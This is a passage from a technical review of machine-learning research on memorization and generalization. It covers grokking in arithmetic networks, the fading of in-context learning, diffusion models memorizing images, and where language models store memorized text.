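In a later paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model on a similar labeling task with 12,800 classes and examined its internals as in-context learning faded. The model still copied a label from the sequence rather than relying on memory alone, but it used stored knowledge to choose which label to copy.

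The induction heads in the second layer barely changed during the switch, but the heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. To confirm this, the researchers took models from various points in training and replaced their second layer with the final version, and the models behaved much as before. When the researchers froze the first layer partway through training, the switch stopped.

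The new method consists of skip-trigrams, which also seemed to have replaced an induction head in Hernandez and colleagues' two-layer model. This resemblance suggests checking the earlier head in the induction circuit for damage. Prefix matching measures the later head's attention, which depends on the earlier head marking each token with the one before it. An intact induction head could therefore score low because it no longer receives this information.

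The training data can also preserve in-context learning, which persisted when the labeled images always included an exact copy of the one to be identified. Singh and colleagues saw the same result in a 12-layer model, though neither of their papers tested large language models. Ordinary text has many distinct words, some far more common than others, and both properties delayed the fading of in-context learning in the earlier experiments.

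### No repeat in larger or compute-optimal models

Nobody appears to have made the induction-head measurement in larger or compute-optimal language models trained on repeated data. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the rise in loss with compute-optimal training, but did not measure any circuits. The measurement is practical in larger models. Aoyama and colleagues made it in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) followed individual induction heads through the training of models with 3 billion, but neither study varied how often documents repeated.

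The developers of Pythia, a public family of language models, trained one set of models on a text collection called the Pile and another on a deduplicated version. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) explains why comparing the two sets is not a clean test of repetition. The deduplicated collection has about 207 billion tokens, but both sets of models trained on about 300 billion, so the deduplicated models went through their data about 1.45 times. Even if the two sets had equally strong induction heads, the reason might simply be that few documents in the original Pile repeat often enough to do harm. A clean test would need new models that differ only in how often documents repeat, with prefix matching measured throughout training.

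## Does a data-limited model pass from memorizing to generalizing?

Some small networks trained on a limited set of arithmetic problems memorize the answers first, then learn to solve new problems after thousands of passes over the set. Researchers call this late jump in test accuracy grokking. The evidence that it happens in the pretraining of large language models is weak. Image generators trained on few pictures change in the opposite order, learning general structure first and memorizing later.

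In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered the effect in small transformers that learned to fill in arithmetic tables. One task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 97 hours. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the equations were its only source of information about how the numbers relate. The researchers trained it on some of the equations and tested it on the rest.

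Their best-known result comes from the division version of this task, with half of all equations in the training set. The network got almost every training equation right within 1,000 updates but took nearly a million to do as well on the test equations. At 512 equations per update, that is about 110 passes through the training set to memorize it and 110,000 to generalize. Test loss rose until about the 100,000th update, so a developer watching it would have had good reason to stop training.

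Models took longer to generalize when they had less training data. In a task about combining permutations, when the training set held 25–30% of all equations, cutting the data by 1% increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more closely together.

### The circuit behind the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method that a network learns for addition on a 113-hour clock. Their one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800 examples, and generalized after around 10,000 passes. It adds numbers by rotating around circles:

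1. The network converts the inputs a and b into sines and cosines of the angles wₖa and wₖb, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called a frequency.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of wₖ(a + b), using identities such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score, which is roughly

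score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, because every cosine is 1. A single frequency would not separate the answers well. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 would score 0.998, because its angle is off by 112/113 of a full turn. With all five frequencies, the same answer scores only 1.4.

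To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The network computes its answer from ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Every pair of numbers uses all ten, whereas a datapoint feature would represent only one pair.

Once the researchers knew the finished circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before performance changes suddenly. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are left in the output, and it falls as the general circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are removed from the output, and it rises as the network relies less on memorized answers.

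| Phase | Passes | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The general circuit formed well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. So a network can be forming a general circuit for thousands of passes while its test loss makes it look as if it is only memorizing.

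These measures could not have predicted the jump, because the researchers needed the finished circuit to define them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as typical of progress measures and says that researchers have demonstrated them most completely in grokking. The analysis also took a lot of manual work for one small network with one task. A language model has many more circuits, most of which nobody has mapped.

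### Why the general circuit wins

Why would a network change at all once it gets every training example right? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point to weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ‖θ‖ is their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), and α is the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, giving the correct answer a higher score, or logit. Higher logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces a given logit with a small norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

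Varma and colleagues argue that grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than memorizing but slower to learn. They illustrated this with a simulation of two competing lookup tables, a general one that worked on new examples and one that didn't. Test loss fell late when the general table was more efficient and slower to learn. It never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables were equally fast to learn.

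The number of training examples determines which circuit is cheaper. The rotation circuit already gives the right answer for a new pair of numbers, so adding that pair to the training set costs it nothing. A memorizing circuit has to store the new pair, which takes more norm. Let P_gen be the norm the general circuit needs for a given logit, and P_mem(D) the norm needed to memorize D examples with the same confidence. P_mem starts below P_gen for a handful of examples and rises with D, so if there are enough possible examples, the two become equal at a critical dataset size:

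P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

Memorizing is more efficient than the general circuit only when the dataset is smaller than the critical size, D_crit. The weight decay strength α does not appear in the equation for D_crit, so stronger weight decay may change how long grokking takes but should not change the critical size.

Varma and colleagues tested how the norm each circuit needs to produce a given logit changes with dataset size. For the memorizing circuit, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. For the general circuit, they used networks trained on large datasets, in which the trigonometric method accounted for more than 95% of the output. The norm needed rose with dataset size in the first group and stayed flat in the second, although it varied considerably between networks with different random starting points.

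If this account is right, extra passes can't make up for too few distinct examples. They give the network time to find the more efficient solution but don't change which solution that is. A network trained on a dataset below the critical size should therefore keep memorizing however often it sees the data.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether weight decay changes the threshold for generalizing. Stronger weight decay left the threshold unchanged in Jermyn's toy networks, as the theory predicts, but lowered it in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments.

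### Grokking in reverse

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a general solution if its training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 addition pairs until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on only a subset of those pairs. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, test accuracy changed sharply with the size of the subset and hardly at all with the strength of weight decay.

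Fine-tuning a language model with many passes over a small text collection follows a similar sequence. The arithmetic result shows that a general circuit can disappear just because the examples that made it useful are gone. It doesn't show how small a text collection must be for this to happen.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might keep a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and in at least six, test accuracy rose late and only partway. One of these networks reached around 70% accuracy with about 2,000 examples. Networks that had already generalized kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. The critical size therefore depends partly on where a network starts, and Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified.

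A bigger problem is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-update run, although Nanda and colleagues found that their networks needed some form of regularization. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself mildly favors efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still possible.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay between memorizing and generalizing to the overall size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit their training data easily, but test loss is low only when the weights are in a middle range of sizes. A network that starts with very large weights therefore memorizes quickly and generalizes only after its weights have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this finding to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate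 it on arithmetic. A long delay can thus result from the training settings, whatever the task.

### How model size changes the outcome

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the efficiency account to models of different sizes. On the 113-hour addition task, larger networks could memorize more and needed fewer examples to generalize. A network with a width of 64 needed about 3,000 examples, compared with about 4,000 for a width of 32.

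These trends offer a circuit-based explanation of double descent. With 2,600 training examples, test accuracy first rose with model size, fell to zero for widths between 24 and 40, and then rose again. The smallest networks cannot memorize all the examples, so they can lower their training loss further only by learning part of the rule. Medium-sized networks can memorize everything, and for them memorizing is more efficient than generalizing. Larger networks have a lower critical dataset size, so the general circuit starts to dominate again. The dip disappeared with 4,000 or more examples.

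Huang and colleagues then mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples whose answers were random, so the network could only memorize them. The network now had to be about 1,570 times larger before it generalized on addition, and the number of random examples made little difference. Giving each task its own parameters reduced the size required.

This is the arithmetic experiment most relevant to repeated text, because pretraining also mixes rules with details that a model can only memorize. Hernandez and colleagues likewise found that memorizing a small pool of text disproportionately damaged a general copying circuit. The 1,570-fold figure should not be applied to language models, because it comes from the best of three runs at each setting on a single artificial task.

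### Which solution does the network find first?

In Huang and colleagues' framework, a network groks if it can memorize its training set and the set is above the critical size. But Song and Ye found that small networks with ample capacity to memorize the data still generalized without delay. They propose that grokking depends on which solution the network learns faster.

They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division, using half of all equations on clocks of 97 to 139 hours. For each size, they measured two times. The generalizing time is the number of passes until the network gets 99% of the test equations right. The memorizing time is the number of passes until it gets 99% right on random data containing the same amount of information. They fitted these times with two formulas:

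T_gen = 8.02 × 10^8 × p^(−0.452) × N^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

p is the number of hours on the clock, N is the number of parameters, and f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the random labels would fill. Larger networks both memorize and generalize faster, but for small networks the memorizing time falls much more quickly with size than the generalizing time.

For a 113-hour clock, the formulas predict that a network with 200,000 parameters needs about 120 passes through the data to generalize and 210 to memorize, so it should generalize first. A network with 400,000 parameters needs about 57 passes to generalize and 25 to memorize, so it should grok, meaning it memorizes first and generalizes later. The two times are equal at around 240,000 parameters, where the network could store more than four times the information in its training labels.

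The ten clock sizes fell in almost the same order whether ranked by measured crossing point or by the network size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. The measured times also depend on whether dropout is on when training accuracy is recorded. Song and Ye recorded it with dropout on, but when they turned dropout off for the measurement, the memorizing time was two to fourteen times shorter, which would move the crossing point toward smaller networks.

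Some of the disagreement with Huang and colleagues may come from differences in experimental setup. Song and Ye used more examples and added dropout, which makes memorizing harder, and both choices favor early generalization. The two accounts also explain different outcomes, since efficiency determines which solution a network should settle on after long training, while learning speed determines which one it finds first.

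The formulas also predict that consistent grokking disappears at every model size on clocks of more than about 168 hours, because larger tables take longer to memorize. Song and Ye still found consistent grokking in five cases above that limit, on clocks of up to 191 hours. But at 193, 197 and 199 hours, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. Grokking may therefore occur only when a dataset is large enough to favor learning the rule but small enough for the network to memorize first.

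### Expert pathways in a language model

Language models trained on one pass over a huge corpus are far from that situation, but Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They followed 10,000 training texts in each of four areas, including mathematics and code, across ten pretraining checkpoints. They counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed steady. Benchmark scores in the same areas began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized many of the texts.

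Li, Fan and Zhou then looked for internal changes during the delay. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and activates only a few for each token. A text's pathway is the list of experts it mainly uses in each layer. To compare two pathways, the researchers counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

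Early in training, most texts followed nearly the same pathway. The pathways diverged as the model learned, then became more alike again after the loss on those texts leveled off. They converged most in the early layers but moved further apart in the last layer.

Benchmark scores were higher when pathways were more similar, and their correlations with pathway distance were between −0.93 and −0.98. Training loss had no consistent relationship with the scores. However, each correlation uses at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that rise or fall steadily during training will be strongly correlated. A second measure, of how smoothly routing changes from layer to layer, is harder to interpret because its published formula gives higher values to more erratic routing, but the paper's results treat higher values as smoother.

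The delay looks more like ordinary learning than grokking. OLMoE saw its corpus roughly once, and Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that its loss on a text could level off before the model had trained on that text. A model can't have memorized text it hasn't seen, so a low loss on that text comes from generalizing. In the arithmetic experiments, the networks did well on training examples while still doing badly on new examples of the same kind. The OLMoE study instead compares predicting text with answering benchmark questions, and a model could easily learn to answer the questions later without having memorized anything.

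The sharpest jumps in the paper are also partly a result of how the researchers grouped the questions. They grouped each question by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered it correctly, so accuracy in each group has to jump at that checkpoint, even if the model is improving gradually overall.

The pathway result still shows that the model came to process related texts in more similar ways while its loss on them barely changed, an internal change that measuring loss alone would have missed. But the study involved too little repetition to show whether a model that has memorized repeated text would later replace those memories with general features.

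### Image models that memorize late

Diffusion models trained on few images show the opposite order. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, trained a model on 4,096 small photographs and examined its output after about 600, 2,100 and 49,000 passes through them. The generated images improved at first, but the model eventually began to reproduce individual training photographs.

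To see what changed inside, the researchers altered each training image in several ways, added noise, and recorded the model's representation of each version. The average over the versions is the stable part of the representation, and each version's deviation from that average is the residual. In any direction of the representation space, one can divide the variance of the stable part across images by the variance of the residual. If λ̄ is the average of this ratio over a suitable set of directions, the invariant contamination ratio (ICR) is

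ICR = 1 / (1 + λ̄)

The ICR is 0.2 if the stable part varies four times as much as the residual, and 0.5 if the two vary equally. A low value means the representation mostly reflects what is in the image and changes little with cropping or noise.

When Li, Jia and colleagues trained models on full datasets, the ICR fell throughout training as the generated images improved. With 4,096 images, it fell and then rose. The share of generated images that closely matched a training image stayed near zero until the ICR reached its minimum, then increased. The same sequence occurred with 10,000 and 20,000 images from ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection.

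The stable and residual parts of the representation help explain the rise. With 50,000 images, the stable part kept growing during training and the residual grew only slightly. With 4,096 images, the stable part stopped growing but the residual kept growing. The model seems to have run out of shared structure to learn and then used more of its representation for incidental detail. Images with similar stable parts became less alike in content as memorization set in, which suggests that the general features also got worse.

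The ICR measures sensitivity to alterations and noise, so it does not directly show whether a model has memorized images. A developer could use it as a warning without generating any images, but can recognize the minimum only after the ICR has started to rise.

### When to expect each order

Memorizing first and generalizing first both make sense if we distinguish the solution a model learns first from the one with the lowest training loss, including any weight penalty.

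| | General solution has the lower total loss | Memorizing has the lower total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model memorizes first | Grokking | Memorizes and stays there |
| Model generalizes first | Generalizes without delay | Generalizes, then memorizes |

In modular addition, the rule predicts every answer with certainty. Memorizing can't improve on that, so training favors the more efficient general circuit once the dataset exceeds the critical size. Varma and colleagues list the question of why the general circuit takes so long to learn as still open.

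Images and text contain details that no rule can predict, so memorizing the training examples can lower the training loss further than learning general patterns alone. For example, an image model that has learned only general patterns cannot restore every detail that noise has erased. The model should still learn general patterns first, because many different examples reinforce them, while a detail specific to one document is reinforced only when the model sees that document again.

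A language model that makes many passes over a small corpus therefore most likely generalizes first and memorizes later. This order fits the multi-epoch experiments, where test loss usually improved for several passes before it rose, and Singh and colleagues' finding that in-context learning appeared and then faded. Strong weight decay can prevent the later memorization by penalizing the weights it requires, and so can a corpus too large for the model to store.

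Test loss sometimes falls again after that rise, as Muennighoff and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues both saw. The loss curve then looks like grokking. Neither team tracked the models' circuits during the second fall, so it could reflect a new general circuit, the recovery of an old one or simply less overconfident predictions. Hernandez and colleagues' model was also still receiving new text.

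A model may also memorize before it generalizes on some parts of a corpus but not others. Basic grammar appears in nearly every document, so a model is unlikely to memorize examples of it first. A rule that appears in only a few hundred examples, such as the syntax of an obscure programming language, is closer to the arithmetic case. With enough passes, a model might memorize those examples and learn the rule much later, but the average loss over the whole corpus would barely change when it did.

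## Where in a trained model does memorized text sit?

When a language model recites memorized text, it depends unusually heavily on parts of its weights that it hardly uses for most text. It also relies on the machinery that predicts ordinary text, so memorized text does not seem to sit in a separate store. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that saw a few passages many times within a large corpus, not from models short of data.

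### Recitation and repeat counts

A typical recitation test, such as the one in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), gives a model the first k tokens of a sequence and has it always pick the most probable next token. The sequence counts as memorized if the model reproduces the next k tokens exactly. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models recite more of their training data, and that models recite a text more often if it appears more times in that data. *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024) found that memorization grows roughly with the logarithm of the repeat count, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from one to 10.

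Such comparisons can mislead, because text that appears often on the web may also be easy to predict. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing how many times to insert each passage (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The inserted text made up at most 0.08% of the tokens, far below the 3% at which Hernandez and colleagues saw damage, and it did not harm the models' general abilities.

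With the same number of copies, the larger models memorized more, and the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. A repeat count is therefore of little use without knowing the size of the corpus.

Whether text counts as memorized also depends on the test. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, memorization of Wikipedia passages was detectable from the loss at four copies, but from recitation only at 16. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model could almost always pick out a missing personal detail when it saw the rest of the text, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. Most of the experiments below identify memorized text by recitation, so they leave out text that the model memorized too weakly to recite.

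### Why memorized directions look flat

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a difference between the weights that serve recitation and those that serve everything else. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. For a small change δ to the weights of a fully trained model,

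change in loss ≈ ½ × δᵀHδ

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. A direction is sharp if a small change in the weights along it raises the loss a lot, and flat if such a change affects the loss little.

Earlier research linked memorized examples to sharp directions by measuring curvature on one example at a time. A direction that is sharp for one memorized passage can look flat when curvature is averaged over many passages. Suppose we average over 10,000 passages. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 on every passage, so its average is 1. A direction that helps recite a single passage might have a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the others, so its average is only 0.01.

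The Hessian is too large to compute for a language model. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its Hessian would have 1.6 × 10^15 entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which builds the Hessian from two much smaller matrices:

H ≈ G ⊗ A, where A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

Here a is the list of activations entering the weight matrix, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. In the example, A and G together have only 116 million entries. The shortcut assumes that the activations and the gradients vary independently.

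K-FAC also splits the weight matrix into components that each pair a principal direction v of A with a principal direction u of G. Each component detects the pattern v in the input and adds the pattern u to the output. Its estimated curvature is μ × λ, where μ measures how strongly v appears in typical inputs and λ measures how sensitive the loss is to u. A component that few inputs activate therefore has low curvature.

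### How far the two kinds of text separate

Merullo and colleagues measured A and G for the open language model OLMo-2 7B on about 20 million tokens. They then compared its activations on ordinary text with those on memorized passages, which it could continue correctly for 48 tokens from a 64-token prompt. At layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Both kinds of text use both sets of directions, but in different proportions.

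The separation was larger in an image classifier with 86 million parameters, trained for 300 epochs on images of which 10% had random labels. In the last layer, the sharpest tenth of the directions responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labeled images as to memorized ones. Stronger weight decay usually made the separation clearer.

### What happens without the flat directions

To test whether recitation needs the flat directions, Merullo and colleagues removed them from three layers of OLMo-2 7B (23, 24 and 25). They edited only the MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. In two of the three weight matrices in each MLP, they kept the sharpest components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature:

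edited W = Σ over kept pairs of (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) × uᵢvⱼᵀ

The number in parentheses is the strength of that component in the original matrix W.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Completing famous quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia with an article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
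| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

After the edit, the model recited almost no memorized text but kept most of its logical reasoning ability. It also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with loss rising by about 0.18 nats per token. Some memorized text remained, and shifting where the prompt started or ended increased the longest correct continuation from about 7 tokens to 13.

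Merullo and colleagues also suppressed recitation in OLMo-2 without using curvature, by removing the weakest components of the weight matrices, which can be found without any data. The model still recited 3.0% of training passages and 17.5% of quotations, and its general loss rose slightly less than with the curvature edit. In the image classifier, however, the curvature edit was clearly better. It cut the share of memorized images that received their random label from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share that received the correct label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had evidently learned features that could identify the memorized images, but memorization had overridden them.

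In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may suffer because the model had memorized common sums, or because it calculates precisely using directions that little other text uses. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Accuracy also fell by 78% on some of the rarest types of fact, such as which person runs a company, but hardly changed on the most common types. A flat direction is one that few inputs use, so it may be used for a rare fact or a specialized skill just as easily as for a memorized passage.

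### The data used to measure curvature

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the account in networks small enough not to need K-FAC, though they still treated each layer separately. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs stayed near its maximum, but the network recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, the same procedure did not separate the two groups at all.

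For a second classifier, the researchers gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they measured curvature only on correctly labeled photographs, keeping just the sharpest directions across all layers suppressed the wrong labels. When they included the mislabeled photographs, this method no longer separated the wrong labels from the correct ones, although individual layers still showed some separation. The averaging argument predicts this, because memorized examples raise the measured curvature of their own directions.

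Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers on a regression problem like that of Raventós and colleagues, using too few distinct training tasks. The transformers first learned a general method, then got worse at new tasks as they memorized the training tasks. Removing flat directions from the MLP in the second block recovered about half of the lost performance on new tasks, so part of the general method was still present after it had stopped showing in the predictions. Removing flat directions from the attention heads in the same block made performance worse.

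### Recitation uses general machinery

If memorized text were stored in its own weights, a model that had never seen a passage should lack the weights needed to recite it. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) tested this with pairs of Pythia models that started from the same checkpoint. Both models in a pair continued training on the same data, but one also saw a set of new passages repeatedly.

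The model trained without those passages already predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly. For the other tokens, the researchers copied activations into it from the model that had memorized them. They copied either the output of an attention or MLP component, or only the component's input, which the receiving model then processed with its own weights. In most layers, copying the input was more than half as effective as copying the output at producing the next memorized token, so the receiving model's components had already learned most of the necessary computation from ordinary text.

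A few early layers reached only about 30%, so they probably hold more information specific to the passages. But copying activations at any single layer rarely produced more than one or two memorized tokens, and almost never four, so no single place held the passage. Huang, Yang and Potts suggest that a model memorizes some tokens and fills in the rest as it would in any text. This would explain their finding that shuffling a passage's tokens usually made it harder to memorize.

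Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. When they set no more than 0.002% of the parameters of a billion-parameter Pythia model to zero, it stopped reciting the memorized passages in their sample. Its loss on comparable passages that it had not memorized rose by less than 0.1. In models of up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

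These results are compatible, because a model's ability to recite a text can depend on a component that does not store it. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) describes small models, trained on random sequences of zeros and ones, in which attention heads pass information about the sequence to the MLPs, which store what the model has memorized. Damage to one such head could prevent the model from reciting many sequences that are still stored in the MLPs.

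Requiring an exact match also overstates how much of the memory an edit removes. If an edited model has a 95% chance of getting each token right, it will reproduce only about 19% of 32-token passages exactly. Eichin and colleagues tested their edit on the same 64 memorized passages they had used to choose the parameters, so its effect on other memorized text is unclear.

The apparent location of memorized data also differed between experiments. In Pythia, the training signal for memorized passages was spread through the model but strongest in the early layers and the MLPs. The most effective edit to OLMo-2 7B was in layers 23 to 25, well past the middle, while in the image classifier it was in the first and last layers.

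### Confining memorized text during training

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan argue in *Memorization Sinks* (2025) that removing memorized prose after training will always be difficult. They trained a small language model on 20,000 short stories, plus 100 more repeated 128 times. They also trained a comparison model whose repeated stories contained strings of random tokens. Removing the neurons most responsible for memorization worked well for the random strings but less well for the natural stories. They also proved, for a simplified network, that gradient descent does not settle on a solution that keeps a memorized example separate from general features.

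Ghosal and colleagues found that one remedy, reserving some neurons for repeated text and letting only that text update them, made the model worse because the other neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the reserved neurons did further harm because the rest of the network had come to depend on them.

Their own method lets every story update a shared set of neurons. In the main experiment, 70% of the MLP neurons were shared, and the other 30% formed a pool of "memorization sinks":

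1. Each document has an identifier that switches on a fixed selection of the sinks, about 30% of the pool, whenever the document appears.
2. The sinks outside that selection stay off, so the document cannot overwrite what they have stored.
3. After training, the developer removes the whole pool.

The method relies on the shared neurons forgetting details of a document between its appearances. Those details survive in the document's sinks, while general patterns remain in the shared neurons. Removing the sinks raised loss on the repeated stories to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorized them. Loss on new stories stayed close to that of a model trained ordinarily with repetition, and was lower than that of a model trained without the repeated stories.

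In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between loss on the repeated stories and loss on new ones, so the method reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it. The method requires developers to recognize copies of the same document. It still worked when 10% of repeated documents had the wrong identifier, but not when 50% did.

### Sequences that return after apparent forgetting

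Eichin and colleagues describe how training on other text erodes a memory. The change in a passage's loss from one update is

change in loss = −(sensitivity) × (size of update) × cos θ

where sensitivity is the size of the passage's own gradient and θ is the angle between that gradient and the update. For memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the corpus, updates from other text tended to have a negative cosine, which raises the loss. Further copies then had to restore the memory. Updates from other text had almost no average effect on memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer. The erosion was weaker in larger models.

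The timing of the copies matters for the same reason. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memorization of them. When they inserted the same number of copies in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout training.

A model may still store a passage that it cannot recite. Duan and colleagues followed passages that Pythia-1B had apparently seen only once, using checkpoints from updates 10,000 to 20,000. Some passages that the model could not recite at first became recitable later, although it had not seen them again. To test whether the early checkpoint already contained the information, they tried 200 sets of small random changes to all its weights and kept the best result for each passage. This recovered many of the passages that later became recitable, but not passages the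 model had yet to see.

The recoverable passages already had unusually low loss at the early checkpoint, so a developer could find them without altering the weights. Wei and colleagues tested loss as well as recitation, so this also makes it likely that the early passages in their experiment really had faded.

The model probably did not learn these passages from a single exposure. Duan and colleagues' examples include a standard copyright license and a website disclaimer, which appear on many pages with small changes. When Huang, Yang and Potts examined recited passages that seemed rare, they found templates, slight variants of common text, and sequences that the model could infer. They then showed a 6.9-billion-parameter model new passages once, in batches of 128, and it could recite at most about 12 tokens. The random changes may therefore have recovered text that the model had memorized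 from many similar copies.

### What changes when data are scarce

Repeating a whole corpus should not by itself make memorized directions look sharp, because each document still makes up the same share of the data and has the same weight in the average curvature. Repeating only some documents increases their weight. In the example with 10,000 passages, a passage that appears 100 times in the sample would raise the average curvature of its direction from 0.01 to about 1, level with the grammar direction. An edit that removes flat directions could then miss the most heavily repeated text. Measuring curvature on text without the extra copies should help, as it did for Bernstein and colleagues.

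Their regression result also suggests that some of the damage from repetition may be reversible. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated data impaired copying, but they did not establish whether the copying circuit had disappeared or other components were overriding it. Removing flat directions from a model trained on repeated data would be one way to find out.

The proportions measured in these models may not carry over to data-constrained ones. The Hubble models trained on 12 to 500 tokens per parameter, almost all of them distinct, while the data-constrained run described earlier had only three unique tokens per parameter. A model trained on so little text has fewer examples to learn shared patterns from, and a pattern that appears in only a few documents may be as flat as a memorized passage.

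The image classifier is closer to training on repeated text in one respect, since it made 300 passes over its data. But it memorized random labels that contradicted what it had learned from other images, whereas a repeated page of prose mostly agrees with the rest of the corpus. Ghosal and colleagues found natural stories harder to remove than random strings, so repeated prose is probably more mixed in with general abilities than the classifier's random labels, which separated cleanly.

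## Does varied wording change how facts are stored?

Varied wording changes how facts are stored, at least in small models trained on invented biographies. Models that saw one fixed text about each person hundreds of times could recite it but could rarely answer questions about the person. They answered almost every question when they saw the same facts equally often but in several wordings and orders.

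Repeated facts differ in how often a model sees them and in how many wordings. These are hard to separate in ordinary text because a famous person's birthplace, for example, appears both in copies of one page and in many independently written pages. Researchers can use invented facts to vary one and hold the other fixed.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. They gave each person a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per attribute. Each sentence used one of about 50 templates for its attribute. The person's name appeared only in the first sentence.

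The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, such as which company Anya Briar Forger worked for. They tested it with the same kinds of questions about the other half, for whom it had been trained on biographies but no questions.

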